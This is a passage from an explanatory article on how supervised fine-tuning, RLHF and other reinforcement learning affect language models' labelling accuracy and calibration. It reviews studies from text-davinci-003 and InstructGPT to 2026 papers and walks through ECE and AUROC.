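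Text-davinci-003's zero-shot lead more likely came from making better use of the bare instruction than from being much better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three solved examples probably teach a model little about that judgment, so if it explained the lead, most of the lead should have remained when the examples were added. The effect of prompt wording also supports this explanation. On MNLI-m, the wording of the zero-shot prompt hardly affected text-davinci-003's accuracy, while text-davinci-002's varied by several points. With three examples, the two versions were about equally sensitive to the wording.

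MNLI-mm, which has the same task as MNLI-m but uses texts from other genres, fits the pattern less well because text-davinci-003 was still 12 points ahead with three examples. However, text-davinci-002's scores there had a standard deviation of 11 points, so one bad prompt may account for much of the gap.

Scale AI found a similar effect when the models labeled 250 Yelp reviews positive, negative or neutral. Text-davinci-003 was over 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002 zero-shot, but with four examples it scored 87.2% and text-davinci-002 scored 91.6%. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in that model doing well. The four-shot result went against that interest, but the difference was only 11 reviews, which is weak evidence that text-davinci-002 was really better.

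Examples could also remove text-davinci-003's disadvantage relative to text-davinci-002. On the laptop reviews, it was 2.5 points behind without examples and half a point ahead with three. The change was larger in a harder version of the test, for which the researchers altered the reviews using a program called TextFlint. One alteration reversed the sentiment towards features the question didn't ask about. A review that praised both the screen and the keyboard might be changed to criticise the keyboard, and the correct label for the screen would still be positive. On the altered laptop reviews, text-davinci-002 scored 53.0% and text-davinci-003 only 39.6% without examples. With three examples, they scored 54.0% and 55.6%. On the altered restaurant reviews, text-davinci-003 went from 18 points behind to 2 points ahead.

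*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same two versions on other benchmarks, with identical settings for every model and usually one solved example. Neither version was consistently better on multiple-choice questions. Text-davinci-003 scored 63.7% on MMLU against 62.1% for text-davinci-002, and 70.6% against 65.5% on WinoGrande, which tests what a blank in a sentence refers to. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, text-davinci-002 led by 64.9% to 60.4%. Text-davinci-003 gained more on tasks other than labelling. For example, it solved 57.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, against 29.3% for text-davinci-002.

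### Did RLHF make the model worse at some tasks?

Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes models' answers more human-like but "compromises their ability to solve some tasks". They wrote that text-davinci-003 matched text-davinci-002 on most tasks but did worse on sentiment classification and semantic matching, their name for the paraphrase tasks.

The paper's QQP scores contradict its claim about semantic matching. Text-davinci-003 scored higher there zero-shot, with one example (80.9% against 77.7%) and with three. The paper also lists text-davinci-003 as the best of the six models at zero-shot semantic matching. Text-davinci-002 scored higher only on MRPC, by 2.6 points zero-shot, 0.1 with one example and 4.2 with three, and the 4.2-point gap is well within the variation between prompts.

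The evidence on sentiment classification is no stronger. On IMDB, text-davinci-002 led text-davinci-003 by half a point zero-shot and by 1.6 points with three examples, but trailed it by 2.1 points with one example.

CoNLL 2003, a set of news texts in which the model has to find the names of people, places and organisations, gives better evidence of a loss of ability. Text-davinci-003 scored about four points lower than text-davinci-002 with zero, one or three examples in the prompt, and scores varied by only one or two points between prompts. But on ACE 2005, another test of finding names, text-davinci-003 scored 54.1 with three examples and text-davinci-002 scored 35.7. If RLHF had damaged a general ability to recognise names, text-davinci-003 should have scored lower on both datasets.

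Ye and colleagues suggest that RLHF might not raise accuracy because it adds little knowledge that helps a model understand a task. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain the 18-point zero-shot gain on QQP, and their experiments could not test it.

### Format failures in the GPT-3.5 family

Some of the lowest scores in the study reflect the format of the answers. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model that can't follow the requested format may score zero on its written answers, whereas choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability would on average do no worse than guessing. In their results, davinci scored 22.8% on HellaSwag, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

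A score below chance is therefore a reason to look for unreadable answers, but it can have other causes. In Ye and colleagues' test, davinci scored 32% on MRPC without examples, although the researchers could read all 100 of its answers. With three examples it scored exactly 68%. About two-thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so davinci may have called every pair different in the first run and every pair the same in the second. Text-davinci-001 averaged 21.6% on the same task, less than it would have scored by always choosing the rarer label. Unreadable answers probably contributed to that score, and one solved example raised it to 70.4%.

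When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their zero-shot prompts to the base model davinci, the share of outputs that contained a usable answer fell from 100% to 0% on MRPC and from 100% to 33% on QQP. It hardly changed on IMDB.

Models with chat training had a different problem, which was that they tended to write more than the scoring rule allowed. On SQuAD, a reading test, the exact match measure gives credit only if the model's answer is the same as the reference answer. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858, and the reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". A model that writes "The Virgin Mary allegedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous" is right but scores zero. The more lenient F1 measure, which counts shared words, gives the sentence about 55 out of 100.

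| Model | Exact match, zero-shot | Exact match, three-shot |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 65.3 | 76.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.3 | 77.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.7 | 61.3 |

Ye and colleagues noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo's full sentences often contained the correct answer, and that it gave words or phrases instead when shown examples. Text-davinci-003 scored 22 points below text-davinci-002 without examples but one point above it with three, so its zero-shot deficit was probably also mostly due to format. The zero-shot scores alone would make it look as if RLHF had badly damaged reading comprehension.

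In part-of-speech tagging, the model labels every word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. On a set of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, gpt-3.5-turbo reached 77.2% when given three examples. With one example or none, it produced too few readable outputs to score. Text-davinci-001 never produced enough. The study leaves such results blank, so an average over the remaining scores would overstate the performance of a model with missing results.

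Examples could also make the answers less usable. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, a companion study from the same group, examined why accuracy on IMDB fell when they added examples. The prompts listed "positive" and "negative" as the options, but the models often answered "neutral", and more often as the number of examples grew. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had fine-tuned the models on sentiment data with three labels. They also found that short examples worked better than long ones. Some of text-davinci-003's drop in accuracy from 91.5% to 85.7% came from reviews it gave a label that wasn't on the list, so the drop doesn't show that it had become worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

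### Other differences between the two tests

The researchers tested text-davinci-002 on 1,000 texts from each large dataset and text-davinci-003 on the whole dataset, because OpenAI limited the number of requests. With a sample of 1,000, chance could move an accuracy of 52.6% by about three points in either direction, which is too little to explain the zero-shot gaps on the inference tasks but enough to explain the one on MRPC. Both versions labeled all 331 laptop reviews, where the 2.5-point gap amounts to about eight reviews. The base models were tested on only 100 texts per dataset, so comparisons with them are even less precise, including the one behind the paper's claim that text-davinci-002 showed an "alignment tax" relative to code-davinci-002.

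The choice of prompts is another problem. Ye and colleagues collected a large number and kept the three that performed best on each dataset, which makes the scores higher than a typical user would get. The paper does not specify which model they used for the selection. Their companion study, which mainly examined text-davinci-003, describes the same selection procedure and reports the same scores for both versions. If the researchers picked the prompts by testing text-davinci-003, part of its zero-shot lead may come from wording that favors it.

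Three prompts are also too few for a stable average when the results vary so much. With one example, text-davinci-002 averaged 51.1% on MNLI-mm with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. The paper's appendix has a second set of zero-shot scores, some of which differ considerably from those in the main tables. Text-davinci-002 gets 38.1% on SNLI instead of 47.4%. On IMDB, text-davinci-003 leads by 1.2 points instead of trailing by half a point. The large zero-shot leads on inference and QQP appear in both sets, while the small gaps on MRPC and IMDB shrink or change direction.

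Even the large leads may come partly from differences in training data. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model's results on a task may depend heavily on whether its supervised fine-tuning data included that kind of task. They cite text-davinci-001, which failed at part-of-speech tagging but came close to the later models in reading comprehension. If OpenAI had added pairs of similar questions to text-davinci-003's training data, its zero-shot score on QQP could have risen for that reason alone. The study is evidence that text-davinci-003 was much better than text-davinci-002 at several labelling tasks when the prompt contained only an instruction, but it can't show how much of this improvement came from PPO.

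### Labelling accuracy in recent versions

The closest recent counterpart is *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), which tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with fixed prompts. Each version graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives the grade directly. With EXAM, it judges how well the passage answers a list of questions about the topic, and a rule converts those judgements into a grade. The table shows how often some of the versions gave the same grade as people on the 2019 test set and, for UMBRELA, the correlation with human grades, where 1 is perfect.

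| Version | UMBRELA: same grade | UMBRELA: correlation | EXAM: same grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 0.609 | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.6% | 0.557 | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 0.535 | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 0.547 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45.0% | 0.600 | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.7% | 0.594 | 52.3% |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered accuracy by 20 points with one prompt and raised it by 6 with the other. On the 2020 test set, accuracy fell by 22 points with one prompt and rose by 1 with the other.

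The correlations suggest that the newer versions hadn't lost much of their ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. A version that graded every passage one step lower would have the same correlation with human grades, but it would no longer match any of the grades it used to match. Under UMBRELA, Qwen3-8B matched human grades far less often than Qwen2.5-7B but correlated with them slightly better, so the boundaries between its grades had probably shifted. A tester could check for this with a confusion matrix and might fix it by rewording the definitions of the grades.

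Yu and colleagues also counted the passages that an older version graded correctly and its successor got wrong. With UMBRELA, the figure was 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% for the one from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The 28.0% makes sense as a share of all passages, which means that GPT-5 mini got wrong almost half of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly. The paper describes it as a share of the older version's correct grades, but that can't be right. GPT-4o mini was correct on about 58% of the passages in the two test sets together, so losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by only 16 points, and the paper reports a drop of 21.

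Chance variation doesn't explain the changes in Gemini Flash, since accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across three repeated runs. The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the older and newer versions' reasoning for each lost grade. With UMBRELA, it attributed 31.3% of the losses to too much attention to a single keyword or detail, the most common cause, and 4.6% to faulty formatting. With EXAM, it judged that the reasoning was sound but the final score contradicted it in 18.3% of the losses. These figures are less certain than the accuracies, because a Gemini model was assessing models from its own family and the researchers checked only 50 of its verdicts by hand.

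A newer version of a model often gets some answers wrong that the older version got right, even when it improves overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these losses negative flips. In each of five updates to open-weight models, the newer version solved more HumanEval programming problems in total but failed between 10% and 25% of those the older version had solved.

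Accuracy also does not rise steadily over a series of releases. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) had OpenAI's models look for faults in software requirements. The median F1 score rose from 0.05 for GPT-4o to 0.43 for GPT-5, but was lower for later releases, at 0.31 for GPT-5.1, 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.30 for GPT-5.5. Ordinary accuracy barely moved after GPT-5, staying between 0.65 and 0.68, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the decline in F1.

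A large improvement in accuracy can also depend on which texts are counted. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the models had to match anonymous texts to descriptions of their authors, and accuracy rose from 25% for GPT-4o to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer version sometimes declined to answer, which GPT-4o never did. When the prompt presented the task in an institutional setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left 36 of 99 texts unlabelled, and the accuracy figure excludes them. The paper says the overall pattern is consistent with a deliberate change in training, but like the other recent studies, it compares finished products whose developers had changed many things at once.

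## Accuracy when both methods start from the same model

Comparisons of released products can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of other changes between versions, such as a new base model. Researchers can rule out most of these other causes by training copies of one model with different methods and testing them all on the same prompts. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the training each copy received or from chance.

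Even when both copies start from the same model, their training can differ in more than the method. RLHF normally follows SFT, so the RLHF copy gets additional training, including thousands of human comparisons that the SFT copy is not trained on. The researchers also choose a learning rate, a stopping point and a source of answers for each copy, and a bad choice can make either method look weak. Experiments with a shared starting model are stronger evidence than comparisons of products, but their strength depends on how well the researchers matched everything else.

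### What raters preferred in InstructGPT

The classic experiment of this kind is InstructGPT, from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-3 in three ways: SFT on human demonstrations, RLHF with PPO, and PPO with ordinary pretraining text mixed into the updates (InstructGPT). At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few-shot prompt showing it how to follow instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT copy's in 73.4% of comparisons.

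PPO started from a different SFT model, so the 73.4% only approximates the effect of adding PPO to that SFT copy. The copy had made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO's starting model had made two, with 10% pretraining text in the mixture. Ouyang and colleagues tried several such starting models and found that the choice had little effect on PPO's results, so this flaw is probably small.

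The researchers also compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of standard language tasks, including classification, rewritten as instructions with answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. They also much preferred the SFT copy to both models, though it had learned from human demonstrations on only about 13,000 prompts, which resembled real customers' requests. All three had supervised training, so the difference between them came from the data.

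None of this shows which model was best at labelling. Classification made up only 3.5% of customer requests, and classification and question answering together about 18%. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model could therefore win most comparisons by writing better stories and emails while labelling texts no better than the other model. The FLAN and T0 models might have been the better classifiers, since they were trained on such tasks, but the paper's table of automatic test scores doesn't include them.

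### Labelling scores in InstructGPT

That table includes three public tests with short, fixed answers. In SST, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In RTE, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a passage, and in WSC, it decides which noun a pronoun refers to. These are the accuracies of the 175-billion-parameter models, in per cent.

| Test | Solved examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
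|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (872 sentences) | 0 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| SST | 15 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RTE (277 questions) | 0 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| RTE | 15 | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| WSC (104 questions) | 0 | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| WSC | 15 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |

On sentiment, the training method made almost no difference at this size. In the zero-shot test, PPO classified 11 more of the 872 sentences correctly than SFT did, and InstructGPT classified six fewer than SFT. Adding 15 solved examples to the prompt improved every model more than any of the chat training did.

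On RTE, PPO led SFT by 13 points (37 questions) without examples, which is more than chance would normally produce. With 15 examples, it led by three questions. Text-davinci-003's lead over text-davinci-002 on inference tasks shrank similarly when the prompt included examples. PPO and SFT are known to start from the same base model, so their result makes it more likely that preference training mainly helped the model act on a bare instruction. InstructGPT fits this explanation less well, since it still led SFT by 18 questions with examples.

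Whether PPO lowers accuracy also depends on the size of the model. The SFT copy with 1.3 billion parameters labelled 87.3% of the film-review sentences in SST correctly without examples, and the PPO copy 81.7%. With 6 billion parameters, the figures were 88.8% and 82.0%. PPO did not lower the largest model's accuracy. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training raised the 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 90.1% but left the smallest model's at 81.2%.

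For SST and RTE, Ouyang and colleagues took the labels from token probabilities, so a model was not penalized if it would have written something other than a label. The scores in the table therefore would not show whether a habit of hedging left texts without a label. InstructGPT did tend to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told the raters to reward epistemic humility.

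### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to behave as people want. The losses were clearest on HellaSwag, two reading tests scored by words shared with reference answers (SQuADv2 and DROP), and a translation test scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The table gives the largest models' zero-shot scores.

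| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The SFT copy also scored lower than GPT-3 on all four tests, although the alignment tax is usually blamed on RLHF. On DROP, it lost almost as much as PPO. With four solved passages in the prompt, however, the SFT copy scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, while PPO reached only 27.8. The SFT copy had evidently kept the ability and needed examples of the expected kind of answer. The examples helped PPO less, so more of its loss was in the ability itself, though wordy answers may still account for some of it.

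Mixing in pretraining text partly reversed these losses. For every answer the model wrote during PPO, the researchers added eight pieces of text from GPT-3's original training data. This removed the loss on HellaSwag and most of the loss on SQuADv2 and in translation, without making raters like the answers less. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on the two reading tests and in translation. The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead. In experiments with the smallest model, a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the reading scores, and it lowered the answers' reward-model scores.

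For someone who wants labels, the results on individual tests are more useful than the average, because the heavy losses were in tasks where the model writes its own answer. When the largest PPO model chose between fixed options without examples, it scored four points lower than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and six points lower on WSC, but higher on SST and RTE.

### Unfamiliar inputs and varied answers

A deployed model receives texts unlike those it trained on, and a method that does well on familiar data may do worse on them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fine-tuned it to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF starting from the SFT model, which is a cleaner design than InstructGPT's. Both versions then summarised news articles, which neither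 had seen in fine-tuning, and GPT-4 judged each summary against a reference summary.

RLHF did better than SFT on both the posts and the articles. Both methods got worse on the articles by about the same amount, so RLHF kept its lead but did not adapt better to the new kind of text. Best-of-N sampling, which chose from 16 of the SFT model's summaries, beat RLHF on both kinds of text. In this task, most of the benefit came from having a reward model, which can be used with or without PPO.

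The evidence that RLHF did better on news articles is weaker than it looks, because human judges did not confirm it. To check GPT-4's judgements, the researchers had people judge summaries of 25 articles from each version. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while people preferred each version's summary 30% of the time. With so few articles, the difference between GPT-4 and the people could be due to chance.

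Kirk and colleagues also tested general instruction following, using existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. RLHF again scored higher on every set of inputs, and its advantage grew most on the hardest new inputs, which were instructions with several interdependent steps. On an easier set of new instructions, the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs was about the same for both methods. The SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, which may have made the difference between the methods smaller than it would be with human demonstrations.

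RLHF also made the summaries less varied. The researchers had each version write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and the RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and general meaning. A stronger KL penalty reduced the variety further, though the researchers had hoped it would increase it. The two versions were about equal on a third measure, which counts how often sentences in different summaries contradict or imply one another.

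Less variety could mean that an RLHF version is more consistent when it labels the same text several times, but Kirk and colleagues tested no classification task, and results from InstructGPT suggest the opposite. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one with "he" and one with "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. They used entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one sentence gets all the probability. On 120 such pairs about occupations, the largest SFT copy averaged 0.50, equivalent to a split of about 89 to 11. The PPO copy averaged 0.62, or about 85 to 15, and InstructGPT averaged 0.74, the same as GPT-3. The SFT copy's 16 passes over the demonstrations may explain why its choices were the most lopsided. Whether RLHF makes a model's choices more consistent than SFT does seems to depend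 on the task and on how long each kind of training lasts.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The title of a later paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, has become a slogan for the idea that SFT teaches a model to repeat its training examples, while reinforcement learning teaches it something it can use elsewhere. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks and then changed the rules.

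In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. The table gives the success rates under the new rules when the model received the cards or surroundings as text.

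| Task under the new rule | Before this training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (single steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

With images, the changes had the same signs. RL raised the navigation score from 35.7% to 45.0%, and SFT lowered it to 2.5%.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% can't be explained by worse navigation alone, because choosing at random among a handful of directions would score far more than 1.3%. The SFT model probably kept writing compass directions, which counted as wrong under the new rule even if they pointed the right way. This failure to follow the instruction would matter in labelling, where a prompt may use different labels from the ones the model practised. GPT-3.5's habit of calling film reviews "neutral" when the prompt offered only "positive" and "negative" may have been a milder case. But a failure to switch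 vocabulary is weak evidence that SFT damages the judgement behind the answer.

Chu and colleagues also started RL from a model that had already had some SFT, so they were not comparing RL and SFT as alternatives. They found the initial SFT necessary because it made the output format stable enough for RL to work. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a long period of SFT on one set of rules can lock a model into those rules, while RL after a little SFT need not.

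### Matching the number of answers

In a 2026 paper replying to the slogan, Hou and colleagues objected that such comparisons give RL more to learn from. In their experiment, SFT did worse than RL outside mathematics when trained on one solution per problem, but matched it when trained on about 138,000 solutions, as many as the attempts RL made.

Two other training sets show that the number of solutions was not the only thing that mattered. One had about 10,000 solutions, one for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL. This was fewer than in the first comparison, but scores outside mathematics improved, possibly because the set left out problems that were too hard for the model. The other had about 39,000 solutions, matching the number of correct solutions in RL, and SFT on this set already came close to RL.

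With 138,000 solutions, whether SFT outperformed RL depended on where the solutions came from. The best mixture took 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. SFT overtook RL by imitating a model that RL had produced. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL and add to it, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

The advantage over RL also did not hold for every base model. When Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL. SFT on the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone scored 39.7.

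To explain why more data helped, the study used a language model to identify the method in each solution, which yielded 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used them more often on the general tests. The additional solutions therefore plausibly taught some transferable reasoning, but the results don't show how much of the original gap between SFT and RL was due to reasoning.

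### Answer format and the MMLU-Pro scores

Much of the doubt comes from MMLU-Pro, where one SFT model scored 1.1%, far below chance. In the comparison with one solution per problem, three of the seven SFT models scored about 1%, and a fourth scored 3.8%. For each of these four, at least half of the training solutions came from Qwen3-14B. The other three, whose solutions came mostly or entirely from the RL-trained model, scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

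The models with the lowest MMLU-Pro scores could still answer exam questions. One that scored 0.7% on MMLU-Pro scored 52.9% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 43.6% for the RL model. This supports the explanation that the MMLU-Pro scoring program couldn't read these models' answers.

The starting model probably had the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro before any further training and 45.7% after RL. But *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) reports 44.0% for the same base model on the same benchmark, with the same family of testing software. The two groups may have read the answers differently, for example by taking the most probable option in one case and searching the written text in the other. Whatever the cause, the base model could already answer almost as many questions correctly as it did after RL, so RL had mostly taught it to answer in a form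 that the software accepted.

MMLU-Pro alone accounts for 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average over the twelve general tests. It also accounts for 3.7 points of the gap on that average between RL and the SFT model that scored 1.1% on it. Part of the early gap between SFT and RL was therefore probably due to answer format. The rest may well be real, but a reader would have to check the unreadable answers on each test to find out how much of it is.

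### What carries over to human feedback

Chu and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both used rewards from automatic checks, so they tested RLVR, not RLHF. The reward model in RLHF can give a wrong label a high score, so accuracy gains from RLVR are no reason to expect similar gains from RLHF.

RLHF and RLVR both train a model on its own answers, so findings that depend on this are more likely to carry over from one to the other. If a version with RLHF does better than one with SFT, the difference may come from how many answers each learned from and who wrote them, because Hou and colleagues closed the gap by changing only those. The problems with format also carry over, because a scoring program treats an unreadable label the same way whatever reward the model was trained with. Neither experiment included ordinary text classification, such as judging film reviews, so they provide little evidence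 about whether SFT or RL makes a model better at it.

### Rewarding similarity to a reference answer

Wang and colleagues trained two copies of each base model on the same 100,000 prompts and reference answers, one with SFT and the other with RL. The RL copy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward for each answer depended on how close its meaning was to the reference, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. They call this method reinforcement learning with supervised reward (RLSR), and it uses no human preferences.

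They tested the models on 18 benchmarks. Three are fairly close to labelling because the model chooses from fixed options: BBQ (social bias), WinoGrande (filling a blank) and MMLU-Pro. The table gives scores after training on Tülu, one of the two datasets, with the larger of the two text-comparison models supplying the reward.

| Model and test | Base model | SFT | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | 43.89 | 49.19 | 47.05 |
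| Llama-3.1-8B, WinoGrande | 77.19 | 76.64 | 78.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 32.95 | 23.11 | 34.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ | 49.31 | 47.22 | 49.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WinoGrande | 75.69 | 74.43 | 74.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 43.97 | 41.62 | 44.10 |

RLSR had the higher score more often than SFT did, but mainly because SFT had lowered the base model's score while RLSR had left it nearly unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, SFT lowered Llama's score by almost ten points, while RLSR raised it by about one. Where training helped, SFT sometimes helped more. It raised Llama's BBQ score by five points, compared with three for RLSR. On the programming test HumanEval, a larger 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 48.2 to 65.2 with SFT and to 59.2 with RLSR.

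One possible reason is that RL changes a model less because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Another is the training settings, since the experiment matched the data well but not the size of the changes to the model. The learning rate for SFT was 30 times RLSR's with Llama and ten times with Qwen. Learning rates for different methods are not directly comparable, but a lower rate for SFT might have reduced MMLU-Pro scores less and also brought smaller gains on HumanEval.

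SFT followed by reinforcement learning, the order used in most products, gave the best results in open-ended instruction following. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT on the other dataset, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after both. Results on tests with fixed options were more mixed. On the Tülu data, adding RLSR after SFT raised all three models' BBQ scores by one to five points but lowered their WinoGrande scores by two to five. A version that users prefer can therefore be better at one fixed-answer task and worse at another, even when the additional training used no new data.

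### Preference-style training for dedicated classifiers

*ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the experiment closest to ordinary labelling, used dedicated classifiers such as BERT rather than chat models. The researchers trained each classifier on labelled texts in the usual way, then added a reward model and a round of PPO, as in RLHF. Although the name refers to human feedback, they constructed the preferences from the datasets' existing labels, without raters comparing answers.

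In SST-5, for example, each film-review sentence has one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". If the correct label is "positive", the preference data rank "positive" first, then "very positive", "neutral", "negative" and "very negative". The reward model learns to score the labels in this order, and PPO then trains the classifier to choose labels with high scores. Ordinary supervised training would treat "very positive" and "very negative" as equally wrong.

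On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the added stage raised BERT's accuracy from 91.9% to 92.2%, or about three more correct articles in 1,000. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 8.4 to 7.0 points. The results below are averaged over five models, including RoBERTa and a Qwen3 model.

| Test set | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in calibration error (points) |
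|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | +0.25 | −1.96 |
| SST-5 (five grades of sentiment) | +1.54 | −1.78 |
| Emotion (emotions in short texts) | +0.61 | −0.94 |

Xu and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds, and the scores usually varied by only a few tenths of a point, so even the small gains are probably not chance. But their only baseline was standard SFT, and the improved classifiers had an extra stage of training. Without a baseline that continued SFT for as long, the study can't rule out that some of the gain came from the extra training.

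The largest gain in accuracy was on SST-5, which makes sense because its labels have a natural order and the ranking shows which wrong labels are close to the correct one. News topics have no such order, so the ranking adds little information beyond the correct label. Ordinary RLHF for a chat model seldom provides correct labels or rankings of labels, because its raters compare complete answers to all sorts of requests, and few of those comparisons are between two labels for the same text.

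## How far each version's confidence can be trusted

Many people use a model's confidence to decide which labels to accept. For example, they might accept every label with a confidence of at least 0.9 and check the rest by hand. Such a rule can fail when the developer replaces one version with another, because chat training can change a model's confidence in a label without changing the label.

The simplest measure of confidence is the label's rescaled token probability. For the mixed film review with 0.48 for "positive" and 0.44 for "negative", the confidence in "positive" is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.44) = 0.52.

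### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In the illustration that Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) give in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort labels into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

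ECE = sum over all bins of (bin's share of the labels) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a version labels 1,000 film reviews, with these results:

| Labels in bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.095, or 9.5 points. The version is overconfident in the top two bins and slightly underconfident in the last. These errors don't cancel because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. Most studies use ten bins, but some make the bins equally wide and others put the same number of labels in each, so their ECE figures are only roughly comparable.

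A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence helps find wrong labels. This version is right on 76% of the reviews, so if it gave every label a confidence of 0.76, its ECE would be zero, but right and wrong labels would have the same confidence. AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

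Rescaling can raise AUROC substantially. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, had the chat model Gemma-3-4B sort AG News articles by topic. The raw token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.427, worse than chance, and rescaling raised it to 0.718.

### What each objective does to a 60–40 choice

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" about each text in a group it can't tell apart, and "yes" is correct for 60% of them. A well-calibrated model would give "yes" a probability of 0.6. Whether training produces that probability depends on what it optimises.

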